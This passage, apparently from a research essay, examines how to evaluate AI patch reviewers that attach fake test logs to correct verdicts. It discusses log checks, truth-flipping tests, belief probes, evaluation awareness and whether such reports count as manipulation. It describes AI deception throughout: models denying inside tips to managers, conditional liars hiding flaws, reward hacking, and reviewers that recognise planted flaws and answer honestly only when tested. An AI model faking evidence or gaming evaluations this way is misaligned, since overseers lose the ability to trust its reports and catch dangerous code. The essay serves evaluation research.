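The last of these matters least for the patch review, because a reviewer that learned to fake logs from its training data is no more trustworthy than one that came up with the idea itself.

Deferred commitment is a problem for any test that asks the AI afterwards what it believed. Shkolnikov raises this objection to Wu and colleagues' puzzles, which used an easier follow-up question meant to reveal the model's belief. The answer shows what the model favours after reading the follow-up, which may differ from what it favoured before.

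A better test is to change what the recipient knows. Shkolnikov's experiment tested whether an AI playing a trading system would deny to its manager that it had received an inside tip. The models leaned towards denial more when the manager didn't already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma 4 26B and 13 for Qwen 3.6 27B. So the models' preferences depended partly on whether the report could mislead anyone. The size of the effect depended heavily on how the questions were worded. For Gemma it was 59 points with positively framed questions and 8 with negatively framed ones, and for Qwen it was 25 points and 1 point.

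An evaluator could do the same with patches by telling the AI in half of the runs that the engineer will see the full command log. If the AI fakes test results much less often in those runs, it was probably faking them to fool the engineer. The indifferent reporter would write its stock line whether or not it was told about the log. The conditional liar would pass this test on any safe patch, because it would have nothing to hide.

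To tell the mistaken deceiver from the well-informed distorter, the evaluator also needs to know what the AI believed about the patch. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and check whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that describing highly capable models as having beliefs is useful.

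But a model's stated belief may not be the one it acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a test for this. Suppose an AI gives each of 200 patches a 70% chance of being safe, and 140 of them are safe. It installs 140 patches, of which 126 are safe, and rejects 60, of which 14 are safe. Its choices track which patches are safe much more closely than its stated probabilities do, so it is acting on information that those probabilities leave out.

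Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. However, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may detect how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

### Comparing the report with the log

Checking each claim in the report against the log exposes every version of the patch review except the conditional liar.

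The log has to record which version of the program each test ran on, as well as whether the test ran. The coding agent that rejected 26 correct programs used commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. If it had reported that its tests passed, a simple check of the log would have confirmed the claim, even though the agent had not tested the original program.

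AI code reviewers can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, which *Beyond True or False* (2026) calls "flawed reasoning, correct answer". The ten models it covers did substantially worse at finding security flaws in code when a correct detection also had to come with sound reasoning. Fewer than 30% of responses had correct reasoning about both the flawed code and its fixed version.

Newer models seem to do better at naming the defect. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches written by coding agents. The reviewers could run their own tests, and most of their rejections of wrong patches named the defect that made the patch wrong. (Two of the same three models judged whether the explanations matched, and nobody checked those judgments by hand.)

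Checking claims one by one doesn't catch statements that are true but misleading. In their simulated shop, Liang and colleagues estimated how much different kinds of misleading talk hurt customers' decisions. After training on human feedback, the most harmful kind was paltering, which means using true statements to give a false impression. Its estimated harm per instance had nearly doubled.

### Flipping the truth

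To find out whether a verdict depends on the patch, an evaluator can add a flaw to a safe patch, leave everything else alone and ask for another report. This is a practical version of the sensitivity condition. Over many patches, the result is a difference between two rates:

J = P("safe" | patch is safe) − P("safe" | patch is unsafe)

For Assistant A, this is 900/900 − 100/100 = 0. For Assistant B, it is 810/900 − 10/100 = 0.8. Neither figure would change if 999 in 1,000 patches were safe, because each rate is calculated within its own group.

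Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. It runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing AI judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges identically. It also points out that J determines how well a judge can compare two groups. Suppose 90% of one team's patches are safe and 80% of another's. Assistant A reports 100% for both teams. Assistant B reports 82% and 74%, which shrinks the real gap of 10 points to 8, or J times the real gap.

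They also give a case in which the more accurate judge is the wrong choice. Of 1,000 responses, 8.3% broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while a second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge was more accurate overall (90% against 85%) but had a lower J (0.49 against 0.61). J gives equal weight to the error rates in the two groups, so a company that fears dangerous patches much more than delays might want a different weighting.

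*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) reports a truth-flipping test on real code. Each of 68 models was shown functions with a security flaw and, separately, the same functions after a fix. For each pair, a model could flag only the flawed version, only the fixed version, both, or neither. The net score is the share of pairs where the model flags only the flawed version minus the share where it flags only the fixed one. This equals J, the flag rate on flawed code minus the flag rate on fixed code, because pairs where the model flags both versions add equally to the two rates and cancel out.

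A coin toss would get 25% of the pairs right, and 65 of the 68 models got fewer right than that. But the coin would also get 25% backwards, so its net score, the share right minus the share backwards, would be zero. The net scores of 37 models were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced, got 17.7% of pairs right and 1.9% backwards in the main set.

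This did not show up in conventional scores. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of the main set of pairs, yet it had the highest F1, a common measure of detection, on that set. A model that flags every function would get an F1 of 0.67 on such a set, about the same as GPT-5.2's.

Shen and colleagues' results show that a reviewer may add little even when it responds to the truth. Nine combinations of model and effort setting reviewed each patch. In total, they accepted correct patches 288 times out of 315 and wrong ones 290 times out of 495, for a J of about 0.33. By the researchers' count, about 16.7% of comparable patches that pass the standard tests are wrong. With that mix, a reviewer with these acceptance rates would be right about 83% of the time, the same as one that accepted everything.

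A truth-flipping test depends on the evaluator knowing which version is bad, but the labels here are open to dispute. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the failing test checks.

A conditional liar that reviews all 1,000 patches perfectly would still call every one safe, so its figures match Assistant A's. Truth-flipping therefore exposes it but cannot distinguish it from an indifferent reporter. Checking the logs can, because the conditional liar attaches real logs to the 900 safe patches and fake logs to the 100 unsafe ones. A well-informed distorter with equally good judgment would score a perfect 1 on truth-flipping, even if it faked every log.

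A low J can also mean that the AI is bad at finding flaws. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested six small open models and found that a probe ranked the flawed version above its fix in 81% to 82% of pairs, while the models' own verdicts did so in only 50% to 57%. So the models' internal activity contained information about the flaws that their answers mostly didn't reflect. A model may not use everything a probe can find in it, so this isn't evidence of lying.

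### Varying the case slightly

The small-variations test is based on the safety condition. The evaluator looks at patches similar to the original and measures how often the overseer is wrong when they believe a patch is safe. If all 1,000 patches count as similar, the rate is 10% with Assistant A and about 1.2% with Assistant B.

Unlike J, these figures depend on how common dangerous patches are. If 999 in 1,000 patches are safe, A's figure falls to 0.1% and B's to about 0.01%, although neither assistant has changed. A company deciding whether to install a patch needs this figure, but a useless reviewer can score well on it when the programmers are careful.

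The evaluator should vary the conditions of the review as well as the patch. Assa (2026), in *The Epistemic Risk of Risk*, describes how an institution can endorse a true claim even though a small change in its data, its model or the model's implementation would have led to false reassurance. For the patch review, an evaluator could reword the request, make a testing tool fail or withhold a file.

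Choosing variations at random may not be enough, because an AI that gets 14% of them wrong would still get 20 random ones right about 5% of the time. It makes sense to search deliberately for small changes that lead the AI to call a bad patch safe. One such change is enough to show that the overseer's belief isn't safe in the strict sense, though no number of correct answers can prove that it is.

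Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, have turned a similar idea into a "reliance certificate" for questions that have no readily checkable answer. They ask a model to choose between two options, such as a laptop and a tablet for college students, and then test whether it sticks to its choice in four tiers:

- T0 repeats the same question.
- T1 rewords the question without changing the decision, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse.
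- T2 makes the question narrower, for example by asking about engineering students.
- T3 broadens the question or moves it to a related case, such as high-school students.

A single change of preference is enough to fail a tier. A recommendation that fails T0 or T1 gets "No Warrant". One that fails first at T2 gets "Conditional Warrant", one that fails only at T3 gets "Basic Warrant", and one that passes every tier gets "Strong Warrant".

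Vardi and Sedoc tried this on 100 questions, with ten repeats at T0, about four rewordings, and eight variations each at T2 and T3. For all seven models they tested, people tended to agree more on recommendations with stronger certificates, and the relationship was statistically significant for six. In a separate set of 40 questions that experts had sorted in advance, average certificates never fell as the experts' category rose.

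Assistant A would earn "Strong Warrant" for every patch because it never changes its answer. Suppose Assistant B approves a patch but correctly rejects it for an old server where it would be dangerous. B's recommendation would get only "Conditional Warrant". That label is fair, since the recommendation does depend on the server, but it doesn't mean A is the better reviewer.

The certificate rewards consistency, whereas truth-flipping rewards changing the answer when the facts change. Measuring consistency is reasonable when nobody can establish the facts, but for patches an evaluator usually can. In both cases, it is useful to follow Vardi and Sedoc's rule of deciding which variations are reasonable before finding out whether the recommendation survives them.

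### Telling the overseer how the AI made the report

The disclosure test measures how much an overseer's confidence falls when they learn how the AI produced its report. Suppose that after any favourable report, the overseer is 99% sure the patch is safe. If they learn that Assistant A says "safe" about everything, their confidence should drop to 90%, the share of all patches that are safe. If they learn Assistant B's full record, it should drop only to 98.8%.

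But if 999 in 1,000 patches are safe, the overseer would be right to stay at least 99% sure after learning about Assistant A, so the test would miss a reviewer that tells them nothing.

The result also depends on how much the evaluator discloses. An engineer who learns only that the well-informed distorter faked its logs will probably stop believing the verdict. One who also learns that the AI reviewed the patch properly might reasonably keep believing it, or might reject it out of annoyance. The evaluator has nothing to disclose about how the conditional liar made today's report. They would have to tell the engineer what it does with bad patches, which they can only learn from a truth-flipping test.

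Some overseers may become less confident whenever anyone draws attention to how an AI works. The evaluator therefore needs a comparison group that reads an honest report and then learns how the AI produced it.

### How far claims depend on beliefs

Truth-flipping measures how far a model's claims depend on the facts. Liang and colleagues' Bullshit Index measures how far they depend on what the model believes. If *r* is the correlation between how probable the model thinks a statement is and whether it asserts the statement, then

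BI = 1 − |*r*|, with *r* = [(μ₁ − μ₀)/σ] × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it asserts, μ₀ is its average belief in the ones it denies, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it asserts. An index near 1 means the model's claims are nearly unrelated to its beliefs.

An index near 0 doesn't guarantee honesty. A model that always asserts the opposite of what it believes has a correlation of −1, so its index is also 0. Liang and colleagues therefore use the sign of *r* to tell sincerity from systematic lying. A sincere model with false beliefs also scores near 0, by design, because the index measures indifference rather than accuracy.

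Suppose an AI gives each of the 900 safe patches a 95% chance of being safe and each of the 100 unsafe ones a 5% chance. If it calls half of the unsafe patches safe and reports honestly on everything else, *r* is about 0.69 and the index is 0.31. If it lies about 99 of the 100, the index rises to about 0.91. If it lies about all 100, there are no denials from which to calculate μ₀, so the index is undefined.

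The formula therefore fails for Assistant A and for a consistent conditional liar, which are among the cases an evaluator most wants to catch. An evaluator could record a score of 1 for any model that never varies its claims. The index also depends on the mix of patches. With 500 safe and 500 unsafe patches, the AI that lies about half of the unsafe ones would score 0.42 instead of 0.31, even though it behaves the same way.

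Liang and colleagues measured a model's belief as the probability it gave to an answer to a multiple-choice question. After training on human feedback, the index rose by about 0.29, and the association between the model's claims and the facts it had been given fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why correct feedback can't guarantee honesty

Friedl and colleagues prove that rewarding an AI for true reports can fail to make it honest, even if evaluators can identify false reports and every reward is correct.

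They represent the AI's situation as a causal influence diagram, a graph showing how facts, decisions and rewards affect one another. Let *Y* be the fact in question, such as whether a patch is safe, and let *o* be everything the AI observes before it answers. The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if, for every other possible answer *y*′,

P_AI(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P_AI(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*)

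where P_AI is the probability according to the AI's own model of the world. In other words, an honest answer is the AI's best guess.

Surprisingly, this definition can count the indifferent reporter's verdict as honest. If an AI knows only that 90% of patches are safe, "safe" is its best guess about a given patch and counts as honest, but its claim to have run the tests does not.

One theorem seems encouraging. Under certain technical conditions, if an AI is capable enough and its observations are enough to settle the question, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. Rewarding true answers would then seem to reward honesty.

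Developers can reward only what their evaluator takes to be true, so an AI might learn to give whatever answer the evaluator would consider correct. Friedl and colleagues call such an AI an evaluation simulator, and they prove two results about when this happens.

If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that gets the best possible reward is an evaluation simulator. For example, suppose the engineer who labels the patches always overlooks flaws that depend on the timing of two operations. The AI will get the most reward by reporting that patches with these flaws are safe, even if it has detected them.

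The other result covers training in which the evaluator never makes a mistake. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Consider two goals an AI might acquire: giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so both goals recommend the same answers there, and the rewards can't distinguish them.
3. In some situation outside training, the evaluator would be wrong, and the two goals recommend different answers.
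4. If the training method has no preference between AIs that do equally well in training, it may produce either one.

The theorem shows only that training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, not how likely this is. It also doesn't cover methods that favour honest AIs in some other way, such as by examining their internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that both understand a question in the same way. Without that assumption, honesty would probably be harder to guarantee, since it might not be clear what an honest answer was.

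The theorem is directly relevant to truth-flipping. Suppose an honest AI and an evaluation simulator have both trained on 1,000 correctly labeled patches and can spot every flaw. On new patches whose flaws the engineer can see, each has a J of 1. On patches whose flaws the engineer would miss, the honest AI still scores 1, but the simulator calls every patch safe and scores 0.

Evaluators can partly solve this problem by planting flaws themselves, because they will then know about the flaws even if the engineer would never find them. This method doesn't cover flaws that nobody knows how to plant.

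### When the AI recognises the test

All of these tests assume that the AI behaves as it would in ordinary use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that if an AI recognises an evaluation and acts on this, its results may not reflect its behaviour elsewhere. Evaluators can look for signs of this by counting how often the AI mentions being tested, or by asking it to tell evaluations from real use. Counting mentions misses an AI that notices but doesn't say so, and an AI that can tell the difference when asked may not consider it unprompted.

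*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

Paired comparisons are especially vulnerable because an AI may be able to tell that a flaw was planted. Suppose a conditional liar recognises 80% of planted flaws as tests and reports those honestly. It calls all of the safe patches safe and 20% of the unsafe ones safe, so its measured J is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Assistant B also scores 0.8, but in real use the liar would call every unsafe patch safe, so its J would be 0.

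Testing more patches of the same kind wouldn't help, because the liar would still recognise 80% of the planted flaws. A better test would use real patches whose flaws were found only after the company had installed them. The evaluator would have to remove any later discussion of the flaw and make sure the AI hadn't seen the fix in training. If the AI catches planted flaws much more often than equally difficult real ones, it may be recognising the test.

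## Arguments for and against counting the case as manipulation

Even if an AI doesn't recognise a test, the evaluator has to decide whether to record manipulation, some other failure or nothing when a report contains fake logs but its verdict is true. There are four main arguments for recording a failure, but only the one about the engineer's autonomy supports calling it manipulation.

### Predicting what the AI will do with a bad patch

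1. Companies evaluate an AI to learn how it will behave later, including on bad patches that nobody else checks.
2. How an AI reached a true verdict predicts this better than the fact that the verdict was true.
3. So an evaluator should record a distorted report as a failure even when its verdict is true.

Simple examples from mathematics illustrate the second premise. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution that reaches the correct answer, 1/4, by cancelling the 6s in 16/64. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a small model learned to copy a hint from the prompt and failed when the researchers removed or replaced the hint.

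An AI's good behaviour on easy cases may not predict its behaviour on hard ones either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for invalid shortcuts in solutions to science and maths problems, such as guessing an answer and checking only that it fits. They flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems but 37.4% on HLE, a collection of very hard questions.

The best reply is that fake logs are a poor guide to an AI's future verdicts. The well-informed distorter fakes its logs but would report any flaw it found, while the conditional liar, whose logs are real, would hide every one. An evaluator who wants to predict verdicts should therefore plant flaws rather than check whether the logs are fake. That seems right about verdicts, but engineers also rely on the logs, and an AI that faked them today will probably do so again.

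### What training rewards

Developers often train an AI by rewarding outputs that an evaluator scores well. If the evaluator scores only the verdict, an AI that fakes logs for a safe patch gets the same reward as one that runs the tests, with less work. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so the AI will probably learn to fake logs.

Mang and colleagues found something similar in maths. Models sometimes make "Miracle Steps", sudden jumps to the correct answer without a valid derivation, which the researchers think are partly due to memorised answers. Rewarding only the final answer reinforces these jumps. When the researchers instead rewarded whole solutions using a marking scheme for each problem, Miracle Steps fell by 71%. The share of problems from a 2024 contest with at least one correct and properly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

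Scoring outcomes accurately may not be enough to stop a model from learning to cheat. The researcher Ariana Azarbal summarises an experiment, *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, in which a model became more inclined to cheat even though every outcome label in training was correct. The experimenters generated answers under one prompt and trained the model on them under another. In an analysis of the model's written reasoning, half of the examples mentioned a test case and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. Training may therefore have reinforced a way of thinking about tests as well as the correct results. It could similarly reinforce the reasoning of a conditional liar that considers faking logs for a safe patch and decides it doesn't need to.

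However, models don't always learn what training wrongly rewards. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), about 9% of the programs rewarded under weak tests were false positives, and an audit found that close to half of these were actually wrong code. The paper attributes this to selection rather than learning, meaning that the model received rewards for bad programs without learning to exploit the tests. The result applies only indirectly to the patch review, because it concerns rewards for wrong programs rather than for true verdicts with fake evidence.

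Rewarding good reasoning can also backfire. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that the models developers use to score reasoning steps can be biased and can be gamed, whereas rewards for correct answers are hard to game if the checker is trustworthy. An AI that loses reward for clumsy fake logs might learn to forge better ones. The training argument is therefore strongest where developers have a reliable check, such as a command log the AI can't edit.

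### The engineer's autonomy

According to the autonomy argument, the engineer has a right to decide about the patch using their own judgment. By faking the logs, the AI uses that judgment to further its own plan. People can object to this even if the plan turns out well for them, so the AI wrongs the engineer whatever the state of the patch.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Claudia Mills as saying that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason may suit them as well as a good one. Renzo adds that manipulators need their target to be able to reason, because they exploit that reasoning. He thinks this is wrong even when they act for the target's benefit, since they still impose an end on someone who should be free to choose whether and how to pursue it. His argument therefore covers the well-informed distorter.

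Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't always reject manipulation. Her main example is courtship, which often involves a good deal of manipulation.

Defenders of the autonomy argument can answer that false information makes it harder for people to achieve their chosen goals. This only weakly supports their case in the patch review, because the engineer wanted to install a safe patch and did. A better answer is that the engineer also wanted to check the patch, and the fake logs prevented that. People may be happy with some manipulation in courtship, but an engineer who asks for test logs hasn't agreed to receive fake ones.

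The argument applies only to overseers who have their own judgment. A script that installs every patch marked "safe" has no autonomy to violate, although the people who rely on it might still have a complaint.

### Knowledge and true belief

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates observes that a true belief about the road to Larissa will get you there as well as knowledge will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, Plato held that knowledge is still better because it is tied down. A traveller who knows the route is less likely to lose confidence if the road seems to turn the wrong way. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* attributes a modern version of this argument to Williamson, who argues that knowledge is more stable than mere true belief.

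Applied to oversight, the argument is:

1. Knowledge survives challenges and guides later decisions better than a true belief that falls short of knowledge.
2. Fake logs can leave the engineer with a true belief that falls short of knowledge.
3. So the engineer can be worse off than with an honest report, even though the patch is safe.

Suppose the login page crashes a week later and a colleague blames the patch. Fake logs might lead the engineer to rule out a cause that nobody had tested, whereas real logs would help them see what the AI had tested.

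Stability can't be the whole explanation, though. The well-informed distorter used fake logs because they were more convincing than the real ones, so the engineer's belief may withstand challenges better than it would have after an honest report. It becomes fragile only when someone discovers the forgery.

The main objection is that a belief's value comes entirely from its truth. Linda Zagzebski compares a true belief to a good cup of coffee, which is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Similarly, if the engineer's belief is true, a reliable source seems to add nothing to its value. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth swamps the value of reliability. Crispin Sartwell goes further and says that knowledge is just true belief.

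*The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge* (Dutant 2012) accepts that knowledge is no better than true belief but argues that people should still prefer knowledge. It uses an example from Piller in which you can choose 100 lottery tickets or 10, and the winning ticket happens to be among the 10. The larger bundle is worthless, but you should choose it because it has the higher expected value from your point of view.

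A true verdict from the indifferent reporter is like the winning ticket in the smaller bundle. The engineer has lost nothing on this patch, but the company should still prefer a reviewer that checks patches. Dutant's solution seems right, and it turns an argument about harm to the engineer into one about choosing a reviewer.

Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson argue that someone who knows something is more likely to form further true beliefs, because they can usually reuse the reliable method behind that knowledge. Dutant objects that knowing is then only a symptom of having a good method, not a way of getting one. This objection is a problem for a theory of why knowledge is valuable, but not for an evaluator, who studies an AI's report for symptoms of how the AI works. Edward Craig thinks that people have the concept of knowledge because they need to pick out reliable informants.

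The table shows how far each argument applies to each version of the patch review.

| Argument | Mistaken deceiver | Indifferent reporter | Well-informed distorter | Conditional liar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Yes | Yes | Only for the logs | Yes, but its report gives no warning |
| Training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if training reinforces its reasoning about faking logs |
| Autonomy | Yes | Weakly, since it may have no plan | Yes | No |
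| Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Weakly, since the engineer probably knows | Depends on the theory of knowledge |

### The verdict was correct

A manager might object that there is nothing to record, since the company employs an overseer to get correct verdicts and it got one. Fehige and Wessels trace a direct wrong in deception to the false belief it causes, and the engineer has no false belief about the patch. This objection applies to all four versions, but it is strongest for the well-informed distorter, whose next verdict will probably be right too.

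But people can manipulate others without misleading them. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a man fakes a suicide attempt so that a police officer will take him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist realizes he is faking, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has manipulated her by exploiting the rules. An engineer could be in the same position if company policy required them to install any patch with passing logs, even logs they suspected were fake.

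The claim that overseers want only correct verdicts is also doubtful. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of how developers score AI answers in training, notes that a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as wrongly rewarded if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning. Similarly, a manager who is deciding whether to keep using the reviewer has reason to complain, though one who cares only about this week's patches may not.

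### Simplification, teaching and well-meant lies

A process criterion may be too broad. Good explanations leave things out and sometimes say things that aren't strictly true. A chemistry teacher may say that electrons circle the nucleus like planets. A report may say "all tests pass" without mentioning three tests for an operating system the company doesn't use. Parents may invent monsters to keep a child out of a dangerous attic. The argument is that an evaluator who flags everything that misrepresents the evidence or reasoning will flag many outputs that people want.

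In a recent book, Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no strict definition, because influences resemble its typical cases to different degrees. He still counts many harmless influences as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes better, and he thinks manipulation isn't typically bad.

Anyone writing a report has to select what to include, but that doesn't excuse every selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with Jones, a job candidate on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

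An evaluator can also judge a technique by the role it plays. In their study of science problems, Ren and colleagues count a numerical search as a shortcut if it replaces the derivation a problem calls for, but not if it only checks a result the model has already derived. By this standard, leaving out three irrelevant tests is harmless, but leaving out a failed test on the login page is not, because the engineer uses those results to check the verdict. Patricia Greenspan's view that immoral manipulation violates the terms of a relationship supports a similar conclusion. Pupils generally expect teachers to simplify, whereas an overseer who asks for logs expects real ones. A well-informed AI that distorts the logs therefore still violates those terms, even if its motives are good.

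The remaining difficulty is that judging roles takes expertise. Ren and colleagues used a panel of AI judges and compared it with human experts on hard problems. The panel wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions the experts considered clean and missed 39% of the ones they considered shortcuts. If 50 of 1,000 reports contained a shortcut, a panel with those error rates would flag about 190 reports, and only about 31 of the flags would be right. (The false-alarm rate must be much lower on easy problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions in total.)

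### What the word "manipulation" suggests

Someone could accept that the fake logs are a failure and still object to calling them manipulation:

1. In ordinary speech, "manipulation" is usually an accusation, and the EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only where there is significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.
2. The safe patch harmed nobody.
3. People who read that an AI "manipulated its overseer in 12% of reviews" will assume that it did harm.
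4. So evaluators should keep the word for harmful cases.

Manipulation sometimes benefits its target, and most people think it can still be wrong when it does, so the first premise doesn't show that manipulation has to be harmful. A nudge that helps people may still wrongfully manipulate them. The law can also have its own definition of manipulation. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough if it picks out the cases a government should regulate.

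The third premise is harder to answer. A definition can be clear and still mislead people who never read it. Allen Wood argues that words such as "manipulation" are more useful if they refer to objective facts that can support a moral judgment than if their meaning includes the judgment. An evaluator could follow that advice by writing "attached fake test logs to a correct verdict". This is more informative than "manipulation", and readers wouldn't take it to mean that the patch was dangerous.

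### Finding out what the AI intended

On many accounts, manipulation requires intent. An evaluator often can't establish what an AI intended, so calling the case manipulation might depend more on the evaluator's guesses than on what the AI did.

Some philosophers think people can manipulate others without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to aim at getting someone to do something while being reckless about how you do it, even if you aren't aware of having this aim. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts seem to be a way of making them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend that. Young children can also be manipulative before they can form complicated plans.

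One option is to say that AI systems manipulate people only in a looser sense. Another is to count a system as manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation. That would let an evaluator criticise the company behind the indifferent reporter without determining the reporter's goals. It would also make the label depend on the company's conduct, so two identical AIs could get different labels.

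An evaluator can avoid most of this by recording that the logs were fake, which doesn't require any view about intentions. The objection is a good reason to use the word "manipulation" carefully, but it doesn't justify ignoring the fake logs.

### Recording attempt, distortion and result separately

A natural compromise is to make three entries for each report: whether the AI tried to mislead the overseer, whether the report was distorted, and whether the overseer ended up with a correct verdict. For the safe patch, the entries would be:

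| Version | Attempt to mislead | Distorted report | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken deceiver | Yes, about the patch and the logs | Yes | Yes |
| Indifferent reporter | None, or unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Well-informed distorter | Yes, about the logs | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional liar | No | No | Yes |

Akbulut and colleagues see harm in any attempt at manipulation, and they also give a practical reason for measuring attempts as well as results. If researchers found a strong link between the two, developers could use attempts to estimate a model's influence before release, but the team's own experiments didn't find a consistent link.

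Ren and colleagues' study shows how separate scores might work. One check compares the final answer with the correct one. The judges who look for shortcuts never see the correct answer or whether the model got it right, so a correct answer can't lead them to excuse a bad method. The researchers report both ordinary accuracy and the share of solutions that are correct and free of shortcuts.

The second measure, which counts only correct solutions without detected shortcuts, changes the ranking of models. Among 11 models, most of which have since been replaced by newer versions, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at 48.1%, ahead of Kimi-K3 at 46.9%. On the second measure, Kimi-K3 led with 41.7% and GPT-5.5 had 38.0%.

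Separate scores also helped the researchers interpret an experiment in which they told models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of correct solutions without shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, and accuracy alone would have made the loss of ability look larger than it was. The researchers let models decline because they thought that models might otherwise hide their shortcuts. An evaluator who penalises fake logs should likewise let the AI say that it couldn't run the tests.

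Critics could say that three entries only postpone the decision, because a company choosing a reviewer still has to weigh them. This is true, but companies have good reason to weigh them differently, and they can't if the evaluator has already merged them. A more serious problem is that the conditional liar gets three clean entries for its report on a safe patch, and recording that report differently won't fix this.

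### Whether luck should affect severity

The mistaken deceiver and an AI that successfully covers up a dangerous patch may do the same thing for the same reason. Whether the mistaken deceiver's failure is less serious depends on one's view of moral luck, the idea that the blame people deserve can depend on things beyond their control. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams began the modern debate about moral luck in the 1970s.

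Three of Nagel's examples fit the patch review well. The mistaken deceiver is like a gunman whose bullet hits a passing bird, since the gunman is only a would-be murderer and the deceiver is only a would-be deceiver about the patch. The indifferent reporter is like a drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement, since both take a risk without aiming at harm. The conditional liar is like a man who lived quietly in Argentina but would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed in Germany. He was lucky in his circumstances rather than in the results of his actions, and most people are much less willing to blame him for what he would have done.

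The well-informed distorter doesn't belong with these. Its verdict is true because it reviewed the patch, so there is no luck to discount.

Many legal systems punish attempts less than completed crimes, but the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, gives all but the most serious attempts the same grade as the completed crime. It also judges attempts largely by the facts as the person believed them to be. In an old textbook example, Lady Eldon hides what she thinks is French lace from customs officers, but the lace is English and no duty is owed on it. By the Code's standard, she attempted to smuggle, and the mistaken deceiver likewise attempted to cover up a dangerous patch.

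David Lewis suggested that punishing successful attempts more severely might be defensible as a disguised lottery, in which everyone who makes the same attempt runs the same risk of a heavier sentence. Even if this defense works for courts, it doesn't help an evaluator, because a lottery makes measurements less accurate.

Suppose two AIs each try to cover up 50 patches that they think are dangerous. One is right about 45 of them and the other about 25. If the evaluator counts only the attempts that hide a real danger, the second AI looks little more than half as bad as the first, but only because it is worse at reviewing patches. An update that improved its judgment could raise its count from 25 to 45 without making it any more willing to lie.

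The company still needs to know which patches were dangerous so it can remove them. It makes sense to let results determine how urgent an incident is, but not how badly the AI behaved.

The case for ignoring luck is stronger for an AI than for a person. If only one of two drunk drivers crashes, the crash might be some evidence that he was more careless. But a company can run ten copies of the indifferent reporter, each on a different patch. If one patch is dangerous, one copy lets it through and the other nine have perfect records, even though all ten are the same program and wrote the same report.
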